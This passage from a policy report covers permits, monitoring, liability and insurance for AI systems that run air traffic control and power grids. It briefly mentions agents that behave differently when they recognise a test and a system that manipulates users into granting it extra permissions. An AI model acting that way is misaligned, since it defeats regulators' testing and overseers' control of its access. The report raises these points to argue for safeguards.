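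The Act's definitions narrow this duty further. Montana Code Annotated limits "critical" AI to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase it does not define. It also exempts AI that performs narrow procedural tasks or prepares material for an assessment. A supplier could therefore argue that the law does not cover software that drafts switching plans for an engineer.

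The Act does not require companies to be able to shut the AI down. The original bill, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required them to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a policy with a fallback every year. Lawmakers removed the shutdown duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The final section also omits the yearly tests. The Montana Free Press tracker still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns", which is no longer correct.

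The Act could make it harder for Montana to introduce a permit. The state must show a compelling interest before it restricts the use of computers, and restrictions under the Act include tests and permits. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest. The final version instead lists ensuring that the facility has a risk policy. This change removed the state's clearest argument for a shutdown rule, but the list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend such a rule in court.

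### A permit in five stages

None of these laws sets up a permit whose scope widens as evidence accumulates. A regulator could create one for each function, tied to a particular software version and stated operating limits. The table outlines such a permit for an agent that keeps aircraft apart. The figures are illustrative, and some of the tests build on the earlier calculations.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Trigger for withdrawal |
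|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Direct simulated aircraft | A written account of the function, its operating limits and its known hazards | The simulator no longer matches real traffic |
| Shadow trial | Make decisions on live data that nobody carries out | Satisfactory grades in every competency on unseen exercises, including storms and radio failures | Inspectors find a connection through which the agent could affect a real aircraft |
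| Advice | Suggest instructions to controllers | 75,000 hours of live traffic without a serious error | In simulator tests, controllers miss more than 5 per cent of bad suggestions |
| Limited action | Direct aircraft in one quiet block of airspace, under supervision | Good results as an adviser, a tested independent monitor and a successful takeover drill | A dangerous instruction gets past the monitor, or controllers fail a takeover drill |
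| Wider action | Direct aircraft in more blocks, then at other centres one at a time | A year of limited action, including severe weather, within the agreed error rate | Errors exceed the agreed number, or controllers can no longer handle the traffic without the agent |

Withdrawing permission should normally move the agent back one stage, so that it keeps producing evidence while engineers look for the fault. Withdrawal should take effect automatically, with any appeal afterwards. If the regulator had to justify it first, the operator could point to thousands of stranded passengers and, if the dependence argument is right, would often prevail. On a power grid, another tested controller has to take over at once, so the permit must cover that controller too.

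Each stage also needs limits on access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. The permit should therefore list every connection the agent may use, and staff on shift should not be able to add one.

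Passing through these stages would take years, which would delay improvements if the agent is better than the present service. A regulator could shorten the wait by running shadow trials at several centres at once. It should be much more reluctant to skip a stage, because each one tests something different. For example, a shadow trial measures the agent's decisions but not how carefully tired controllers check its advice.

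### Safety cases and logs

The applicant for each stage would submit a safety case. A useful one starts with a specific claim, such as "this version keeps aircraft safely separated in this block in winds of up to 60 knots". It then breaks that claim into smaller ones about the agent, monitor, radar and staff, each with its own evidence. If the radar changes, the regulator can see which parts of the argument no longer hold.

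A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody believes or checks. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore pay an independent team to look for flaws in the safety case, and publish the team's main objections with the answers to them.

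Logs let the regulator compare the safety case with what happens in service. For every decision, the system should record the data it received, the software version, its output, the monitor's response and anything a person did. Records of controllers' overrides are especially useful because each marks a case where a person disagreed with the system. A copy of the logs should go straight to a store that neither the supplier nor the AI system can alter.

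### Counting errors and near misses

Serious errors are too rare for a regulator to identify an unsafe agent quickly by counting them. Suppose a permit allows two per 100,000 hours. An agent exactly at this limit that runs 15 blocks of airspace continuously for a year would make 2.6 on average. If the regulator suspends agents after the sixth error in a year, this agent has about a 5 per cent chance of being suspended each year through bad luck. An agent with three times the permitted error rate has about a 20 per cent chance of avoiding suspension that year.

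The regulator can detect the difference much sooner by counting near misses. If there are 50 near misses for every serious error, the acceptable agent has about 11 a month and the dangerous one about 33. With a limit of 20 a month, the regulator would rarely confuse the two. This works only if near misses rise in step with serious errors, so the regulator has to choose events that lead to accidents. Failures to ensure separation, like Hawk's, would be a good choice.

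Software can count some near misses from the logs, but people notice others, such as a recommendation that looked sensible and nearly misled a whole shift. Pilots and controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports of such incidents to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A reporting scheme for AI would need the same protection, since a controller may not want to admit accepting a bad suggestion.

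Legal duties to report mainly cover the worst events. The AI Act will require suppliers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but only for high-risk systems, so the duty will have little effect before December 2027. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. That law would probably not cover a bad forecast that no intruder caused, although such a forecast could ground as many flights as a cyberattack.

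### Independent investigation

Accident investigators try to establish what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and leave the question of blame to the courts. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is separate from the FAA and can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

Investigators' independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The BFU counted contradictory international documents, including ICAO procedures, among the causes of the Überlingen collision. An investigator who worked for the body that wrote the rules might have found it harder to report this. By contrast, the early explanations for the ground stop of November 2026 came from the contractor, the FAA and the transportation secretary, all of whom had an interest in who was blamed.

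Investigators of an AI failure need the exact version that was running, its settings and the data it received, so that they can replay the decision. Some models can respond differently to the same input, so one replay is not enough. If a model makes the fatal choice in three runs out of 100, an investigator who runs it once will probably see it behave correctly. The permit should therefore require the supplier to keep every version it has deployed and to hand over any of them on request.

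### Control over updates

A permit means little if the supplier can replace the model overnight. The operator should block remote updates and install only versions that the regulator has on record.

Suppliers can object that approval would delay safety fixes, and a simple example shows that they have a point. Suppose a known fault causes one serious error every 100 days, so a 30-day review costs 0.3 errors on average. Suppose also that one update in 20 contains a new fault that would cause ten serious errors before anyone found it. A review that catches half of these faults prevents 0.25 errors per update:

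1/20 × 10 × 1/2 = 0.25

The review then does slightly more harm than good. A three-day review adds only 0.03 errors. It is worthwhile even if it catches a tenth of the new faults, because that prevents 0.05 errors.

Updates need some review, but not a long review each time. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, can approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. An air traffic regulator could approve routine changes, such as new map data, in the same way, but a retrained model would need new shadow hours, in which it runs alongside human controllers without directing traffic.

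For urgent fixes, the operator could install the update at once and return the agent to an advisory role until a short review is complete. Controllers would then take on the extra work for a few days, which they can do only if the fallback is in good condition. If intruders are already exploiting a security flaw, even a three-day wait may be too long, and the operator may have to disconnect the system until it has installed the fix.

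### Whether regulators know enough

Public oversight depends on a regulator who can tell good evidence from bad. This is hard when suppliers pay far higher salaries than governments, know their own models best and produce most of the data. The FAA, for example, left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control program called MCAS more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

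A regulator can judge a system's performance without being able to build it. The instructors who examined Hawk did not need to read its code, because they knew what good controlling looks like. A regulator can keep its own secret set of test exercises, take logs directly from the control centre and require the supplier to report any change in what the software can do. This argument is convincing for narrow controllers with a limited set of instructions, but weaker for general-purpose agents, which can do far more than any examiner can list and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

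Money and legal powers would help with the shortage of experts. The July law allows the EU's AI Office to demand access to AI systems, appoint independent experts and recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules. But national authorities still oversee infrastructure AI, and some countries were late in setting theirs up, so small countries will probably have to share examiners. A regulator should refuse to approve the next stage until it has people who can evaluate the evidence for it, which gives the supplier a reason to help pay for those people.

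## Legal responsibility: who answers for a failure

After a collision, a regulator can withdraw a system's permit, but the families of the dead also want to know who caused the collision, who deserves the blame and who must pay. These are questions of causal, moral and legal responsibility, and each can have a different answer.

The Zurich controller helped cause the Überlingen collision by telling the Tupolev to descend, but he was working alone and without his visual alert. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash blamed him and killed him in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide. By then a German court had ruled that Germany was liable for the company's mistakes, because controlling German airspace was the German state's task even when a Swiss firm did the work.

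### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that when a machine makes the fatal decision, nobody will deserve the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for the machine when it does not.
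3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither of them can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be justly responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict that the lift will strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and make him miss a meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias does not regard them as mere product flaws. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

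The third premise is weaker for much of the AI proposed for infrastructure. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote, and engineers can freeze a trained model before installing it. The operator can then test that exact version for months and learn roughly how often it fails. Like the employer of a human controller, the operator still cannot predict each error.

Critics of the argument reply that deploying a machine is itself an act that somebody controls. If an agency knows that its system makes about two serious errors per 100,000 hours and deploys it anyway, it has chosen to accept those errors, even though it cannot tell which flights they will affect. The owner of a dangerous dog likewise accepts the risk of a bite without knowing who will be bitten. Matthias anticipated part of this reply in a footnote. He allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper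 warnings, but calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

The critics are right that somebody is responsible for the decision to deploy. But if the agency tested the system well and it is safer than the service it replaced, the decision was good, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the collision. This gap in blame is real but acceptable, since we also don't blame a careful surgeon whose patient dies. The gap is more troubling when a minister, an agency and two companies each made a small part of a bad decision and can blame one another.

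In either case, the law can still require someone to pay. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is the weakest part of his argument, because the law often makes people pay for events they did not control. For example, an employer pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness at work. In Britain, the owner of an aircraft generally has to pay for damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was negligent.

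### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator could do little to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the reputation of the technology.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that their share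 of the blame was far greater than their share of the control.

The same problem arose in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which had relied on one person to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself.

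Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an approved car drives itself. The company behind the self-driving system will answer to the regulator instead. The Act grew out of work by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart. The Law Commission has since been reviewing the law on autonomous flight, including drones and air taxis. Aviation law gives many duties to a named person, such as the pilot in command, and an aircraft that flies itself may have nobody in that role.

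A controller who supervises an AI system needs similar protection. Without it, an employer could keep a person in the control room mainly to take the blame when the system fails.

### A collision after an update

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to direct aircraft around an airport. A contractor built the system on a general-purpose model from another company. The model company releases an update, and the contractor tests it on 2,000 simulated cases, none of which includes an aborted landing. The agency's rules require seven days of shadow running before an update goes live, but a manager allows only two because a holiday weekend is coming.

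Soon afterwards, one airliner aborts its landing and the system clears another to take off into its path. They collide at 600 feet, too low for their onboard devices to order a climb or descent. The human supervisor had nine seconds to notice the problem and intervene.

| Party | What the families must prove | Evidence they need | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | An employee was careless, and proper care would probably have prevented the collision | Update rules, approval records, staffing rotas | The agency |
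| Contractor | It tested the update carelessly, or supplied a defective system | Test cases, fault reports, installation records | The contractor |
| Model company | Its model was defective, and the defect contributed to the collision | Both versions of the model, notes on the changes, complaints from other customers | The model company |
| Airline, on an international journey | The passenger died in an accident on board | The ticket and the accident record | The families and the investigators |

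#### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The families must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused their loss.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If five more days of shadow running would have cost $200,000 and reduced the chance of a $500 million collision by one in 1,000, the expected saving was $500,000, so by this test the manager should have waited. Courts use the formula as a guide because they rarely have such exact figures.

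Proving that the shorter trial caused the collision is much harder. Suppose the updated system mishandles 3 per cent of aborted landings, and the airport has one aborted landing a day. The chance that the five missing days would have revealed the fault is only

1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%

Civil courts usually require proof that a breach more likely than not caused the harm, so the claim could fail even though the manager plainly broke the rule. The claim against the contractor is stronger, because its tests would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault if 100 of the 2,000 had been aborted landings.

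The families may also want to blame the update. Investigators could replay the last minute 1,000 times with each version. If the new version gives the fatal clearance 30 times and the old one gives it once, the update probably caused the failure, because it accounts for 29 of the 30 fatal clearances. If the old version gives it 20 times, the update accounts for only 10 of the 30, and the families would do better to argue that both versions were defective. They can make neither argument if the model company has deleted the old version.

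#### Product liability

Product liability concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of the people who made it. In the United States, a product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design or its warnings. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. If the previous version of the model handled aborted landings better, it is an obvious candidate for that alternative design.

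The two companies would probably blame each other. The model company could argue that it sold a general-purpose model and that the contractor chose to use it to direct aircraft. The contractor could reply that it could not see what the update had changed inside the model. Both statements may be true, and the families would need experts to work out how much each matters.

American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 1981 a federal appeals court treated a misleading approach chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. A program that directs aircraft seems at least as much like a product as a chart does, but the company that supplies the model might argue that it provides an online service rather than a product.

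#### Strict liability

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was careless. In its purest form, it does not require victims' families to prove a defect either. The Montreal Convention places a limited duty of this kind on airlines for international journeys. An airline must pay proven losses of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed in an accident on board. It must also pay proven losses above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

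If the operator of an AI controller had a similar duty, the families would not have to argue about shadow running and replays. The duty would also encourage the operator to invest in safety measures that a court might never have thought to require. The objection is that a careful operator would pay as much per accident as a careless one, which might discourage the use of a system that is safer than human controllers. This objection is weaker if human-run services bear the same duty, because the safer service then pays less overall.

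### Suing the state

In the United States, the families can sue the federal government only because Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the government liable for its employees' negligence, much as a private employer would be. One major exception covers discretionary functions, which are choices based on public policy.

An air traffic control case soon tested this exception. In November 1949 a fighter plane collided with an Eastern Air Lines airliner near Washington National Airport, killing all 55 people on the airliner. The government argued that the exception covered the control tower's work. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Union Trust Co.* (1955), a federal appeals court ruled that the government had discretion over whether to run a tower, but that the controllers had no discretion to run it negligently.

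The US government still pays for controllers' mistakes. In December 2025 it admitted liability for the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. It accepted that both a controller and the Army pilots had made errors.

The government has more protection as a regulator. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the exception covered the FAA's decision to check aircraft designs by sampling, because this was a policy choice about how to use limited staff. The exception might cover the choice to buy an AI controller, or to test it on only certain cases, for the same reason.

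In the hypothetical case, the manager broke a binding rule, and the exception does not protect an employee who had no discretion. If the rule had called only for "adequate testing", the government could argue that two days was a policy judgement. An agency therefore reduces its exposure to lawsuits by writing vague rules, although passengers need specific ones. A permit with binding conditions would remove that advantage.

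AI could also create a gap in liability, because the Act covers negligence by employees, and neither software nor an independent contractor is an employee. If a controller gives a fatal clearance, the families can point to that mistake, but if software gives it, they probably have to find an employee who was careless in choosing, approving or supervising the software. They cannot claim strict liability instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the Act does not allow it. Congress could close the gap by treating the software's instructions as if an employee had given them.

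The Act protects the supervisor who had nine seconds to respond, because families can't sue a federal employee for negligence at work and must sue the government instead. The employee may still be dismissed or prosecuted.

Contractors sometimes share the government's protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a company is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any danger that only the company knew about. Courts disagree about whether this defence applies outside the military. Even if it does apply, an AI contractor would struggle to use it, because no official can precisely specify behaviour that a model learned from data.

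### Utilities and economic loss

American regulators often approve terms of service that make a power company liable to its customers only for gross negligence or worse. People who are not customers may have no claim. During New York's blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old tenant, Julius Strauss, fell on the unlit stairs of his building. A court had already found in another case that the power company, Con Edison, caused the blackout through gross negligence. But New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim against the company in 1985 because his landlord, not Strauss, bought the electricity for the stairs. The judges feared that the company would otherwise owe damages to millions of people.

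A private organisation can share the state's immunity from lawsuits. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that this immunity protects ERCOT, the non-profit company that runs most of the state's power grid. People harmed by the blackouts of February 2021 had tried to sue the company.

Most victims of an infrastructure failure lose only money, which is often the hardest loss to recover. Courts generally reject negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or damage to the claimant's own property. In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, workmen cut a power cable and shut down a steel factory for most of a day. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made on further batches if the power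 had stayed on.

The ground stop of November 2026 shows why courts are cautious. It disrupted the journeys of more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. If each passenger could claim $300, the total would exceed $450 million before any claims from airlines. Few companies would agree to maintain a router if they risked that much liability. But if companies pay nothing for such losses, they have too little financial reason to prevent them.

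A contract can give a customer rights that negligence law does not, but it can also limit the customer's rights. After the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence. Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and so no contractual rights of their own against it.

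### The European Union's new rules

Families in the European Union will have a stronger claim against the two companies under the new Product Liability Directive. It was due to become national law by 9 December 2026 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new directive.

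The directive settles the dispute over software by defining it as a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it online. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished system, so the families could claim from both the contractor and the model company. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to them.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

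The directive also makes the families' claim easier to prove. Once they show that it is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the families show that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

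Only individuals can claim under these rules, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property, so the rules do not help an airline that has lost an aircraft or a passenger who has missed a meeting. A manufacturer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. That defence would be weak here, because the manufacturer could have tested an aborted landing in a simulator.

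The directive does not normally apply to the agency, because the agency only operated the system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under that proposal, courts would in some cases have presumed that a proven breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. That might have helped the families who could prove that the manager broke the rule but not that the missing days caused the harm. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against the agency still depend on each country's law.

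### The dispute over the ground stop

Determining who is at fault can be difficult even when no AI is involved. Officials identified the likely source of the November 2026 ground stop within hours, yet almost three weeks later the parties still disagreed about who was to blame.

L3Harris (2026) blamed incompatible routers and asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the newly installed device, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that HPE also said it did not make the router that needed the change. HPE's chief executive denied that the new device was a router.

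Cisco, which had made the older routers, blamed L3Harris in its own analysis, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco found that L3Harris had put devices with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, though they were better suited to the centre, and had been slow to detect the trouble.

The official explanation also changed. Three days after the ground stop, Duffy pointed to Cisco equipment from 2001 (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). By 2 December he was telling senators that the new router was sound and that "this was our vendor's error", according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. A day earlier, Bedford had told the House that a bad installation had exposed a design flaw, which nobody noticed until three elements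 combined.

Each explanation would support a different legal claim. A bad installation suggests negligence by L3Harris, while incompatible equipment suggests a defective product or a badly designed network. The FAA said the old Cisco routers should have been replaced in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). That suggests the agency was at fault, but the government could argue that when to pay for new equipment is a protected policy choice.

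These explanations may all be partly correct. If it took a faulty line, a badly configured device and old equipment together to cause the ground stop, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Better technical evidence would then confirm that each was a cause, but a court would still have to decide who had a duty to guard against the combination.

The technician could easily become the moral crumple zone, although he did not know the line was faulty and had not decided that one remote site should be able to disturb the whole network. Duffy admitted that his department had expected work there to have little or no effect on the national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. After the January 2023 outage, the FAA publicly named Spatial Front as the contractor involved and revoked the access of the staff responsible,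 according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*. Those staff had accidentally deleted files in a system where such a mistake could ground flights across the country.

This time Duffy put some of the blame on the government, telling senators that there "should have been far better oversight", ABC News reports. He asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including whether it had broken its contract or made false claims, and to audit the FAA's supervision of the company. L3Harris welcomed the investigation.

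The parties even disagreed about whether officials had access to the logs. "I can't get the logs because they own it," Duffy said in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters the day after the outage. Both accounts could be true if the company let officials read the logs but did not give them copies.

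The FAA says L3Harris billed it $950 million in the 2026 financial year, which gives the agency far more influence over the company than a bereaved family would have. The family would have no contract with the supplier and might need a court order to see any records. An agency that buys an AI controller should therefore insist on a contract that gives it ownership of the logs.

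## Compensation: paying for losses no single firm can cover

Families who prove that a company was at fault may still go unpaid, because the company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Economists call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Being judgment-proof also makes accidents more likely, because a firm that won't pay for most of a disaster has less reason to prevent it.

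### Why large losses weaken deterrence

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

If the firm that runs the system is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is only

0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million a year

The remaining $95 million a year falls on victims or taxpayers.

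*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this shortfall can lead a firm to take on an activity that does more harm than good, and to carry it out too carelessly. If the grid system's benefits total $30 million a year and all go to the firm, the firm will run it even though the expected harm is more than three times as large. It will also reject a $20 million safety measure that halves the risk. The measure would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but it would cut the firm's own expected bill by only $2.5 million.

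Shavell found that carelessness is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability, which applies even to careful firms. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million a year, halves the risk and is all a court would require. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm only $2.5 million, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, it would remove the whole $5 million bill, so the firm takes it. But the court has to know which precautions are reasonable, which is difficult with a new kind of controller. Negligence also fails for the $20 million measure, because the firm would rather risk the $5 million.

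Such a firm will also not choose to insure itself fully. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, and $95 million of that would pay for losses the firm would never have borne.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $5 billion. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value at more than $1 trillion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the filing, the company had about $131 billion on hand but had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Such a company might survive one $100 billion judgment, but victims may instead have to sue a contractor, a regional grid company or a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

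A public operator such as the FAA cannot go bankrupt, but it has a different weakness. A permanent Treasury fund pays most court awards against federal agencies, so victims are paid, but usually not from the budget of the agency that made the mistake.

### Why insurers hold back

An insurer can usually cover a loss that would ruin a customer because only a few customers claim in any year. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If their failures are independent, it expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total, and $200 million will be enough in more than 99 years out of 100.

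If all 1,000 operators use the same AI model and always fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it comes as a single $10 billion bill about once a century. The insurer needs access to that money from the first day. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the capital costs $500 million a year, five times the expected claims.

Short operating records make insurance premiums hard to set. Suppose ten similar AI controllers have each run for three years without an accident. By the 3/n rule, those 30 years of operation cannot rule out an accident rate as high as one every ten years. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $100 million a year. Each major update to the controllers also makes their past record less useful for estimating future risk.

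Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is not a forecast. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

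#### What insurers offer

The AI insurance policies on sale are small. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a tenth of the $500 million a single airliner collision might cost. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

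Specialist policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Under the first kind, an operator might lose cover when the supplier replaces the model. The second kind could exclude most large language models.

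#### What insurers exclude

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers are now deciding whether to address AI explicitly in these policies.

Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Another applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work, so it could affect a contractor that supplies an AI controller.

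Whether these exclusions apply to a particular controller depends on how they define generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A language-model agent that directs aircraft almost certainly qualifies. Hawk probably does not, because its developers wrote its rules. A learned model that sets a chlorine dose might qualify, since a lawyer could argue that a dose is a "response".

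Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, but few were yet in use. Filing mainly gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Insurance Journal (2026) noted in July that it may not become clear how widely the exclusions are used until customers renew their policies. Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) describes a Berkley exclusion that the insurer itself labels "absolute", but adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruption involving AI.

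Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that did so. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but its concern about disputes is reasonable. If a faulty line, an old router and an AI forecast together caused an outage, an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI could delay every payment while lawyers argued over the forecast's role.

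### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the $5 billion firm to buy $100 billion of insurance before it runs the grid. At a fair premium of $100 million a year, the firm would pay for the full expected harm, so it would go ahead only if the system's benefits were greater.

The effect of insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's example of a nuclear power company, an insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place, but may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. An insurer of AI controllers could check for an independent monitor and read the logs, but would find it harder to tell whether the engineers had looked thoroughly for faults. If the premium doesn't depend on how thoroughly they look, a fully insured firm has less reason to look than an uninsured firm with $5 billion of its own at stake. The policy should therefore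 include a substantial deductible.

Lawmakers could instead require every operator to have enough assets to pay for a disaster. Shavell objects that this would exclude firms that could pay the expected cost of their accidents every year but not the largest possible loss at once.

Nobody sells $100 billion of insurance cover, so a law requiring firms to carry that much would amount to a ban. If the law required only as much as insurers sell, most of the loss would be uncovered. Congress faced the same shortage when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations.

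### The American nuclear regime

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance, an industry pool and a limit on liability. The table lists the amounts, taken from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
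| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.8 billion |
| Losses above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to pay and where the money comes from | No fixed amount |

The owners pay into the pool only after an accident whose damage exceeds the site's own insurance. The industry therefore doesn't have to hold $15 billion in reserve, but victims may have to wait. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

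The Act also uses channelling, a legal rule that directs all claims for an accident to one party, usually the operator. Reactor owners must accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. People who are harmed do not have to find out whether the owner, the builder or the maker of a valve was at fault.

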